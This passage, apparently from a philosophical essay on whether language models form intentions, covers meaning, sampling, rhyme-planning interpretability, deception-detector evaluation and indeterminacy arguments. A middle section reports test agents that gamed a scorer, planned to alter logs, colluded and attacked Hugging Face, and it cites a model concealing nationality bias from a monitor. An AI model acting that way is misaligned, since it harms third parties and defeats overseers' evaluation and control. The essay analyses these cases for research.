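The harder question is whether the state has the right content. It can play the part of Sita's concept if it is about bats, but not if it is only about which tokens tend to occur together, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye believe. Their second premise therefore depends on theories of content that philosophers already disagree about, and talking about intentions doesn't avoid that disagreement.

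Millière and Buckner set a higher standard than Hattiangadi and Schoubye, one closer to Bratman's. On their view, communicative intentions, such as intending to persuade or deceive, have to be fairly definite, last over time and fit rationally with the speaker's other attitudes. Writing in 2024, they thought that language models might manage some brief coordination within a conversation but probably lacked the lasting, structured intentions that long-term planning requires.

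### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider how a model's words could have meaning if the model has no intentions. They start with a photocopied page, which gets its meaning from whoever wrote the original, even if the original blew into the photocopier by accident. They call this kind of meaning *derivative*.

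To explain how new sentences could have meaning too, Lederman and Mahowald compare simpler programs. A program that picked words at random from its training text might by luck produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would have its meaning, but the sentence as a whole would have none, much as if the wind had blown sand into the shape of the letters. A program that took that sentence from a book and replaced the name might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the sentence's structure. They argue that language models also preserve their training text's intelligibility to English speakers, since models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

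Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that models don't respond to this property. If people had used all the same sentences with completely different meanings, the training text would have been identical, and so would the model. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whichever language a page was in, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, so their argument has to depend on the difference between copying sentences and composing new ones.

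Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text, where nobody uses it for him. A purer case would be a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it, because the parts wouldn't exist until the model drew them.

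If the model has no intentions, the reference would have to come from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models that haven't had such training could probably do the task about equally well.
- **The developers.** One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the new names referred in one case and not in the other.
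- **The user.** A program that generated random prompts could produce this one by chance, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- **The reader.** If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rained, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

The problem disappears if the model itself has beliefs, desires and intentions, since it could then introduce a name as a person does. Lederman and Mahowald argue that, on a view like Dennett's, the model may well have these attitudes, but they don't claim that this view is right.

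A defender of the library comparison could reply that the new name can refer to whoever fits the descriptions in the text. "Was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction" and the other phrases have derivative meanings, and together they may pick out one man. Kripke accepted that people can introduce names in this way, as when the police call an unknown murderer "Jack the Ripper". But somebody has to introduce the name, and it is unclear whether a text can do so without an author who intends to.

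Naming also has some of the features of intention that Bratman described. Once a model has given part of its picture a new name, it has settled what to call that part and has to use the same name in later sentences. However, the name stays in the conversation, where the model can reread it each time, so consistent use may show only that the model is copying earlier text.

### Sampling and choosing

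At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a separate procedure usually picks one at random according to the probabilities

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the *temperature*, which developers or users set. If two tokens score 3 and 1 and the rest can be ignored, the first has a probability of 88 per cent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 this falls to 73 per cent, and at 0.5 it rises to 98 per cent.

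Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a system that produces outputs by random sampling doesn't choose them. A random draw involves no weighing of reasons and no commitment to the result, though it can look like choice because the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Keshet says the same of models that generate several lines of reasoning and keep the most common answer, because counting answers isn't the same as judging one to be right. The larger argument is that moral responsibility requires agents to make commitments, to regard their actions as their own, and to have states that mean something to them and not just to an observer.

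The best reply is that the random draw comes last, after the model has computed the probabilities. A footballer who tosses a coin to decide which corner to aim a penalty at has no reason for choosing left over right, but she still intends to score. Similarly, the draw may settle a model's wording while the probabilities themselves depend on what the outcome would be. Ward and colleagues allow for this by giving the agent a private source of randomness as part of its policy.

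Researchers can then apply the counterfactual test to frequencies. Suppose the report-writing agent takes action A in 88 of 100 runs. If it takes A in only 5 runs when acceptance is already certain, and in 87 when the log is already gone, the pattern points to an intention to get the report accepted, even though chance played a part in every run. If such comparisons could reveal nothing common to the runs, there would be no reason to credit the agent with an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a related objection that Sita's possible answers to a question would all express the same thing, whereas a model may contradict itself. The objection is good where the model's answers do conflict, but researchers have to establish that separately for each subject.

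Keshet's argument doesn't depend on randomness. Keshet would still deny that a model chooses if developers had it always pick the token with the highest score. The objection is that models respond only to statistical patterns, not to reasons as reasons. Some philosophers hold that an action can be free even if it has causes, provided the person would have acted differently given different reasons. Keshet accepts this account but says that models don't satisfy it. A model that stops deleting logs when deletion no longer helps has responded to a change in its reasons, at least in a minimal sense. Keshet would presumably also require the model to recognise the reason as its own, and no comparison of frequencies could show that.

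Intending something also seems to require less than being responsible for it. A two-year-old who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits intends to get them, but few people would hold the child morally responsible for taking them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* allows for weaker kinds of agency by using the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, whether or not it has human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Keshet's conclusion about responsibility could therefore be right even if some models have intentions in the sense the counterfactual test measures.

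## Looking for intentions inside a model

In their behavioural test, Ward and colleagues infer an agent's intention from how it acts when its circumstances change. Researchers who can examine the network can also look for an internal state that functions as an intention. Such a state would represent a future outcome, form before the steps towards that outcome, shape those steps, and lead to different steps when researchers alter it.

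An ordinary forecast lacks the third mark. Anscombe's detective may realise early that the shopper is going to buy butter, but this has no effect on the shopping. Forecasts and intentions are harder to tell apart in a language model, because the model writes by predicting the next word. Rhymed verse is a good test because the rhyme comes at the end of the line and the earlier words have to lead to it.

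### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written any plausible words and searched for a rhyme only at the end.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that Lindsey and colleagues found against that explanation. At the line break before the second line, the model's activations already contained components for possible rhyme words, including "rabbit". When Lindsey's team suppressed the "rabbit" component, the model switched to other rhymes much more often, and the words before the rhyme changed as well. One of the new lines was "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a component for "green",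 the model could end the line on "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

In this couplet, the "rabbit" state has all four marks. The first is often the hardest to establish, but here the word appears nowhere in the prompt, so the state can't be a memory of something the model has read. When an edit removed "rabbit", the model still found a rhyme, as one would expect if it was aiming to rhyme and "rabbit" was a means to that. When another edit put in "green", the model gave up the rhyme, so nothing seems to have checked the chosen word against the larger aim. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce.

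They therefore tested 23 open models with a simpler method. The models had between 1 and 32 billion trained numbers, and the test used first lines from ten families of rhymes. To turn a rhyme in "-ick" into one in "-ain", they compared the activations h at the end of 85 first lines of each kind:

s = 1.5 × (average of h for "-ain" lines − average of h for "-ick" lines)

They added s at a single token and let the model write the next line normally. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B usually continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the edit, it tended to write "enduring sun and rain" instead. In all models except those worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often with the edit as the correct rhyme did without it.

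To test whether the earlier words in a line had prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish the second line. If the model still tends to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" when there is no "brick" to rhyme with, the earlier words make that ending likely. Every model completed lines with words from their original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. When lines had been written under an edit that changed the rhyme family, the models completed them with words from the new family at similar rates. The method also worked on questions. An edit at the question mark that changed the answer from "eye" to "heart" made "an" less common and "a" more common, although the article comes before the noun.

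In Gemma 2 9B, much of the edit's effect on rhymes passed through two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Copying only their activations from an edited run into a normal one reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect on four couplets. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions, so the model seems to have separate mechanisms for the two tasks instead of one general planning ability.

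### Plan, memory or forecast

The edit that worked in every model was at the last word of the first line, which is one half of the rhyme. A model might simply store the fact that the line ended in "-ick" and use it to choose each later word. Changing that stored fact would change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, but the fact would be about a line the model had already read.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the plan at the line break instead. In three families of models, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations there, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced activations to test which ones the models used, only Gemma-3-27B relied on those at the line break. In that model, influence over the rhyme shifted from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Maar and colleagues found a compatible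 pattern, in which edits at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In the other models, the state at the line break resembles the colour unit, which carried information that the network didn't use.

The state at the rhyme word affects what the models write. Whether it is a record or a plan depends partly on its content, and on a view like Millikan's it could be both. A note on the fridge that reads "no milk" both reports a fact and gets someone to buy milk. The "rabbit" state is better evidence of a plan because it picks out a particular word that has not yet appeared.

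Even the "rabbit" state might belong to a system that only predicts what poets write. Poets plan their rhymes, so such a system could better predict the words before a rhyme by guessing the rhyme first, just as the detective can predict flour and eggs if he guesses that the shopper is baking a cake. The system would pass every test above, because it writes what it predicts, and altering its guess would alter its predictions.

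A forecast and an intention should lead to different behavior when something goes wrong. If researchers force an awkward word into the middle of the line, a forecaster has a reason to revise its guess about the ending, whereas a poet set on "rabbit" will look for a way back to it. Maar and colleagues report that models with extra training in following instructions scored higher on most measures of planning than models trained only to predict text. That is some reason to think that planning is more than imitation of poets, but the models trained only to predict text planned too.

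### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

Planning a rhyme means planning only about ten words ahead. The cases that worry people involve aims an agent pursues for days, and the evidence for such aims has so far been of a different kind.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a target program. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want information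 about how the automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers.

Part of the evidence is that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and many were very confident of this. They carried on because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. By the logic of the counterfactual test, an agent that only wanted the flag would have stopped once it had one.

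The agents' other activities fit this explanation. Before the attack, most of their messages were about ways to fool the scorer. At least a fifth of the agents wrote about altering the records of their own actions, and in the cases METR saw, the purpose was always to deceive the scorer rather than a person.

METR also had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each agent gave. An agent could have more than one reason.

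| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labellers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These categories overlap, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had treated those attempts.

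OpenAI (2026) described the motive differently, writing on 21 July that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day as METR's report, likewise describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions. The argument from the flags doesn't rule out this motive, because an agent that already had a flag could still have wanted a solution that looked legitimate.

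The technical report also traces the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for doing so. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. This is compatible with METR's finding if training gave the agents a goal, such as passing by any means, and they investigated the scorer to achieve it. But training may instead have left them with a habit of trying every available method when stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Either a persistent goal or a habit triggered by failure would produce that pattern.

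Many agents may also have been going along with the others. Over 90 per cent of those active on the message board at the time joined in. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A researcher told METR that training had taught agents to cooperate in certain cases, so they may have taken one another's requests as instructions. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which is odd for a system pursuing only its own high score. But several of them reasoned that they had little chance of passing anyway.

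The labels are uncertain. They came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also running about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR had no time to check the labels carefully. The sample also covers only the busiest hour, so it is better evidence of why later agents followed than of why the first ones began.

The obvious experiment would be to rerun the agents, give them proof that the scorer ignored transcripts, and see whether they still attacked. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had closed off access to the research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier called for investigations of both the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them, but this investigation covered only the motives.

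### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Almost everything known about the agents' motives comes from what they wrote while reasoning, but models can write reasons that aren't the ones they acted on. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when they biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote a chain of thought that justified it. Maar and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found the same in newer reasoning models in 2025. They regard this as a form of hidden planning, in which the model settles on the answer first and then writes reasoning that leads to it, as "like a starving" leads to "rabbit". A reader who took the reasoning at face value would correctly identify the model's answer but misunderstand why the model chose it.

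Freedman and Toni's 2026 results on the reasons models give for their choices support the same conclusion. If Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of Claude's activations are right, written reasoning can also leave out that the model believes it is being tested.

The agents' reasoning in July is better evidence than these results might suggest. They wrote openly about cheating and often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, so they evidently weren't trying to make themselves look good. METR searched for agents that were manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on models to make it look acceptable. But an agent can be open about what it is doing and still be wrong about why. For example, the transcripts contain little about hiding from people, but this is only weak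 evidence that no agent had that aim.

An agent that runs for days also keeps much of the record of its aims in written reasoning that it can reread. Researchers can therefore test whether this text guides the agent by deleting a stated aim or replacing it with another, then letting the agent continue. If its later steps follow the edited text, the text was guiding them, and if they follow the old aim, the agent was keeping that aim somewhere else.

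### Labelling examples of deception

A detector that worked on activations would not depend on what a model writes. To test one, researchers need examples they already know are deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody has suitable examples. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and they can't use the detector they are testing to find out.

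Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may whine only because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. To find out whether the dog is more like the poker player, one could see what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit.

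Many examples from AI research are as ambiguous as the example of the dog. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about certain people.

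A test that labels both habits and real bluffs "deceptive" can make a good detector look bad. Suppose that, of 100 transcripts with that label, 70 are habits and 30 are real bluffs. A detector that catches every bluff and no habits scores 30 per cent, while one that catches every habit and no bluffs scores 70 per cent, though it is useless for finding bluffs.

A model's beliefs can be as hard to establish as its goals. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes, so a model that says opposite things in two conversations may have lied in one of them or been honest in both. Researchers can look for statements that a model believes to be false without knowing its goals, but they still need to know its beliefs. If they train a model to deceive, they still have to find out what that model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues think labels taken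 from written reasoning are sound for current models but may not be enough for later ones.

Despite this difficulty, researchers can still vary what a model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its statements change accordingly, as with the sceptical owner. The results give them evidence for a label that is independent of the detector. But each label then requires its own small investigation, and Smith and colleagues warn that for current models the answer may be underdetermined.

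### Whose intention it would be

Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario, because assistants are usually reluctant to deceive otherwise. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is trying to deceive anyone or just following an instruction to play a deceptive character. In the second case, the model may be like an actor playing Iago, who doesn't intend to deceive the actor playing Othello.

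Murray Shanahan and colleagues applied this idea to chatbots in general in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). On their account, the helpful assistant is also a character, and talk of its beliefs and intentions describes the part the model is playing. One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which the model claims to have thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the model may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies. The model had never settled on an object, even though the character it was playing had one in mind. In the rhyming experiments, by contrast, researchers found an internal state for a particular word before the model wrote it.

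The distinction between model and character matters less once the character can act. A state that represents "this character wants the files" is about a character, and a novelist can have such a state without acting on it. But if the state leads the system to take real steps to get real files, and altering the state changes those steps, then the state has the four marks whether or not the system is playing a part.

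In an agent, the language model is only one component, alongside others such as memory and tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether what has content in such a system is the model, a planning module, the momentary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different components may get their content in different ways.

The intention to attack Hugging Face is hard to attribute to the model's weights alone. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, yet METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. OpenAI also later found that running its models with the software and standing instructions used for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

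A single run of an agent may also be too small a unit in which to look for intentions. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left, and the newcomer then organised the work of hundreds of others. Technical resets sometimes erased an agent's recent memory but not its messages, and one agent found messages it didn't remember sending. The plans on the board stood for future outcomes, came before the steps towards them and shaped what many agents did. Researchers could test the fourth mark by changing a posted plan and checking whether the agents' work changed too. If it did, part of what guided the attack was in text that the agents shared, and a search through any one network's activations could have missed it.

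## Arguments that interpretation is indeterminate

METR could not rerun the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so part of the doubt about their motives comes from missing evidence. According to several well-known philosophical arguments, incompatible interpretations would fit equally well even if we had all the evidence, and no further fact would make one of them right. Philosophers devised these arguments with people in mind, so an argument that shows the interpretation of a network is indeterminate may well show the same for the network's users.

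### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Quine's argument that this translation could never be uniquely right runs roughly as follows:

1. The only evidence for a translation is what speakers say and do in various circumstances.
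2. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on its head, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of the rabbit's life. Anyone who points at one points at the others.
3. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the local word for "same". Someone who prefers "rabbit stage" can translate that word as "belongs to the same rabbit as" and make sense of the same answers.
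4. So several complete translations fit all the evidence.
5. There is nothing more to meaning than this evidence can show.
6. So no fact makes one of the translations right.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this conclusion sceptical because it implies that a term only seems to refer to one determinate object. According to Hans-Johann Glock, Quine took the conclusion to show that our intuitive notion of meaning is vacuous.

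In *Determinacy of Translation*, McGinn rejects the fifth premise. We can't observe other people's minds, so a sceptic can always propose strange hypotheses about them, but McGinn sees no reason to take those hypotheses seriously. He accepts that translation is underdetermined but denies that it is indeterminate.

The first premise also fails for a network, because researchers can look inside it. Suppose a network processes video and counts the animals in view, and one of its states is active whenever a rabbit is visible. In one clip, a rabbit with a torn ear goes behind a bush and comes out with that ear hidden. If the network keeps a single record of the animal throughout and can still report the torn ear, it seems to be tracking a lasting thing rather than a series of stages. If the state adds only one to the count when two ears and four paws are visible, the network doesn't seem to be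 counting parts.

Quine could reinterpret the internal states in the same way. Perhaps the record represents a stage that belongs to the same rabbit as an earlier stage, and the count covers rabbits with visible parts. No experiment could exclude these descriptions, because they predict the same results. But both have to mention whole rabbits to describe what the network does, and then add something else. That is a good reason to prefer "rabbit" as an explanation of the network, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks an explanation's simplicity has no bearing on what a state is about.

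### Putnam's permutation argument

Around 1980 Hilary Putnam gave an argument that applies to any language. A version of it works in a world containing only a dog, a cat and a mouse. The language has three names and two predicates, and a permuted interpretation reinterprets both by replacing the dog with the cat, the cat with the mouse and the mouse with the dog.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
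|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | The dog | The cat |
| "Tibs" | The cat | The mouse |
| "Mo" | The mouse | The dog |
| "barks" | True of the dog | True of the cat |
| "chases" | True of dog and cat, and of cat and mouse | True of cat and mouse, and of mouse and dog |

On the usual interpretation, "Rex barks" is true because "Rex" refers to the dog and "barks" is true of the dog. On the permuted one, "Rex" refers to the cat and "barks" is true of the cat, so the sentence is still true. "Rex chases Tibs" is also true on both, and "Mo barks" is false on both. If f is the permutation and F is the set of things a predicate is true of, then

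x is in F exactly when f(x) is in f(F)

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. The same goes for sentences with "not", "and", "something" and "everything", since the permutation neither adds objects nor removes any.

Putnam's first premise is that an interpretation of our language is acceptable if it makes our best theory of the world true. His second is that any such interpretation can be permuted to produce rivals that do this equally well. His third is that whatever we say to exclude the rivals only adds another sentence to the theory. For example, we might insist that "Rex" refers to the animal that causes people to say "Rex". But we can also permute what "causes" and "refers" apply to, so that this sentence comes out true while "Rex" refers to a cat. These premises imply that nothing determines what our words refer to. Putnam did not accept this conclusion, but used it to argue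 against the view that truth is independent of what people could ever find out.

According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*, David Lewis's response to this argument was his most detailed treatment of how thought and language can be about things. Lewis agreed that we can't fix reference by saying more, but he held that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. On his view, if two interpretations fit our use of a word equally well, the word refers to the more natural candidate. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes this as adding a second requirement, eligibility, to the requirement of fit.

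The three-animal world is too small to show the difference, because a single dog is no more natural to refer to than a single cat. In a world with millions of objects, the things that bark have a lot in common, but an arbitrary permutation would make "barks" true of a mix of cats, chairs and clouds. Lewis's constraint would exclude this interpretation even if nobody had ever thought of the constraint. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* disputes the usual account of how Lewis used naturalness, but the constraint is worth considering even if Lewis didn't hold it.

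Lewis's preference for natural contents should be only a default for networks, because training can favour unnatural properties. A network trained to detect tumours in scans might respond to a mixture of tissue density and the make of scanner, if that mixture predicted the diagnoses in its training data. "Tumour" would be the more natural label, but it would hide what the network had learned. Lewis allowed that a less natural content is correct if it fits better, and researchers could show that the mixture fits better by changing the scanner and watching the network's state change.

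Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate and thought it did no harm. He compared interpretations to temperature scales. If Monday is 20 degrees Celsius and Tuesday is 10, then in Fahrenheit they are 68 and 50. Nobody thinks that only one of these pairs gives the real temperatures. Monday is warmer on both scales, which is a fact about the weather, but its number is twice Tuesday's only in Celsius, so that ratio depends on the choice of scale.

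This suggests that we should assert only what holds on every acceptable interpretation. We can say that "Rex barks" is true and implies that something barks, but we can't say that "Rex" refers to the dog. A real case arises in Othello, where rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged but swaps squares c4 and f5. Othello-GPT received only arbitrary labels for squares, and the random games it learned from follow the same patterns in either orientation. So we can't tell from its internal states alone which of the two squares a state represents. Researchers can still say that the state represents a disc as the opponent's, and how that square relates to the others. To say that the square is c4, they have to rely on how people use the labels.

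### Kripke on following a rule

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. In that case, she should have answered 5. The sceptic argues:

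1. If she means plus, something about her must make 125 the answer she *ought* to give, as well as the one she does give.
2. Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus.
3. What she would say in other cases doesn't help. Some numbers are too long for her to take in, and she would get some of the other sums wrong.
4. Any rule she has in mind, such as counting two heaps together, needs an interpretation too, and the sceptic can interpret "counting" in an equally odd way.
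5. So there is no fact that she means plus.

The worry about unobserved cases doesn't apply to the network that adds modulo 113, because it accepts only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers and researchers can test it on all of them. But they would still have to decide which outputs count as errors.

Suppose that one trained copy gives the right sum modulo 113 for every pair except 100 + 20, where it outputs 15 instead of 7. We would naturally say that it adds with 99.992 per cent accuracy. But we could also define *quaddition* as the function that equals 15 for this pair and the sum modulo 113 for every other pair. The network computes quaddition without error. The two descriptions agree on all 12,769 outputs and disagree only on whether 15 is a mistake. Perfect accuracy at addition wouldn't settle the question either, because a network that outputs 7 for this pair could be computing quaddition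 with one error.

Looking inside the network might explain the 15. Perhaps the frequency that should separate 15 from 7 has too small a weight. But this weight is as much a part of the network as any other, so calling it a defect assumes that the network is supposed to add.

Training is a better candidate for a standard of correctness. The researchers' label for 100 + 20 was 7, and if the pair was among the roughly 3,830 in the training set, training penalized the answer 15. If it was among the other 8,900 or so, its label was never used, and quaddition agrees with addition on every label that affected the weights. So do a vast number of other functions, because each unused pair could have any of 113 answers. If a theory defines a network's function by what training rewarded, Kripke's sceptic can therefore raise the same doubt about the unused pairs.

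Lewis answered Kripke with the same idea he had used against Putnam. Addition treats every case the same way, while quaddition makes an exception, so addition is the more natural thing to mean and we should attribute it by default. To mean quaddition, a person would need something extra, such as a decision to treat one case differently. Nothing in the network's training singled out 100 + 20, so 15 is an error. If the developers had deliberately labelled that pair 15, as a hidden mark to identify copies of their network, 15 would be correct.

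I find no comparable default for deciding whether the network represents numbers or the positions of a wheel with 113 notches, since neither interpretation makes an exception for any pair. Researchers could treat this choice as Davidson treated temperature scales and say only that the network's states represent something with the structure of arithmetic modulo 113.

### Trading belief against desire

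As Karl's umbrella showed, a change in belief can make up for a change in desire, and numbers show how exact the trade can be. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella when it goes out. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 0 in any weather, and two interpretations explain the choice equally well:

| | Probability of rain | Score for taking it in rain | Score for taking it in dry weather | Expected score |
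|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 |
| Second interpretation | 0.2 | 5 | −0.625 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−0.625) = 0.5 |

On the first interpretation, the agent thinks rain is as likely as not. On the second, it thinks rain is unlikely but cares much more about staying dry. The argument for indeterminacy is:

1. An agent's beliefs and desires are whichever ones best rationalise its choices.
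2. A rational agent's choices depend on probabilities and values only through their products. In both rows, rain contributes 1 to the expected score and dry weather contributes −0.5.
3. We can extend the second interpretation to every other option by multiplying the option's value in rain by 2.5 and its value in dry weather by 0.625. This exactly offsets the change in the probabilities.
4. So the two interpretations agree about every choice the agent could make, and no fact settles which of them is right.

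New evidence wouldn't separate the two interpretations. A forecast that doubles the odds of rain has the same effect on both sets of products of probability and utility. The same problem arises with an AI agent that behaves well. It may think it is probably taking a test, or it may think a test is unlikely but care a great deal about passing one.

Decision theorists usually avoid this by requiring that an outcome have the same value whatever the state of the world. Suppose we offer the agent a biscuit if it rains or the same biscuit if it stays dry, and it doesn't mind which. If the biscuit is worth v in either weather and p is the probability of rain, then

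p × v = (1 − p) × v

so p must be 0.5. The second interpretation can explain the agent's indifference only by making the biscuit worth 2.5 in rain and 0.625 in dry weather, and the requirement rules that out. The umbrella alone couldn't have revealed this, because staying dry under an umbrella is an outcome that happens only in the rain. Once we know the probability, further choices fix the values of the outcomes, apart from the zero point and the size of the unit. This remaining freedom really is like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

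But the agent's choices can't show that it meets the requirement. Perhaps it does enjoy biscuits more on wet days, just as an AI agent might care less about finishing a task it thinks is only a test. The requirement restores a unique answer by assuming something about the agent's values that we might have wanted to find out.

### Beliefs about what is out of reach

Even this requirement doesn't settle what an agent believes about parts of the world that it can neither observe nor affect. *Representational Scepticism* (J. R. G. Williams, 2016) develops an argument that Lewis had sketched. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in an ordinary world where this will work. On the rival interpretation, he believes things behave normally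 only within a "bubble" a few hundred miles across, and he wants to be rich in a world like that.

Both interpretations predict that Karl hits the seesaw. Williams shows that this result generalises, given one standard theory of rational choice. The theory groups together possible worlds in which Karl perceives and does the same things, and only each group's total probability and average value affect his choices. If Karl gives the ordinary world a probability of 0.9 and the bubble world 0.1, we can swap the two worlds' probabilities and values without changing anything he would do. Lewis held a different theory of rational choice, on which Williams's original argument fails, but Williams gives ways to extend it.

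Karl can't settle the matter by betting, because any bet he could win or lose would have to pay out inside the bubble. If being rich has the same value in both worlds, we can still swap the probabilities. The bubble may be especially small for a chatbot that receives and produces only text. On a strict view of what counts as its evidence and actions, everything except the text is outside the bubble.

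Williams describes three ways to respond. One could accept that Karl has no determinate beliefs about the distant world, look for a different theory of belief, or add constraints on interpretation. Williams later took the last course in a book that Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, discusses. It adds three things to the demand that beliefs and desires rationalise actions:

- **Content that comes first.** Perceptions and basic actions get their content from biological function, following Neander, so interpretation doesn't have to supply it.
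- **Reasonable attitudes.** The right interpretation makes the subject as rational as possible in a broad sense. This includes learning sensibly from experience and responding to moral reasons, as well as being consistent.
- **Inner structure.** People think in something like sentences, with parts that recur in many thoughts, and the interpretation assigns contents to those parts.

The requirement that Karl's attitudes be reasonable rules out the bubble interpretation, because nothing in his experience suggests that the ordinary world stops a few hundred miles away. Lewis's naturalness could have a similar effect, because it favours simpler and more uniform contents.

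Chalmers doubts that an interpretation must give an agent reasonable attitudes. We can easily imagine agents with no morals, or agents that refuse to learn from experience, and we can interpret them when we meet them. He finds it much harder to imagine an agent that violates the simplest rules of logic or never acts to achieve its ends. He suggests that structure can help determine the correct interpretation instead. If perception gives Karl a concept of two things being one metre apart, he can combine this concept with itself many times to think about objects 200 metres away, even if he can see only 100 metres.

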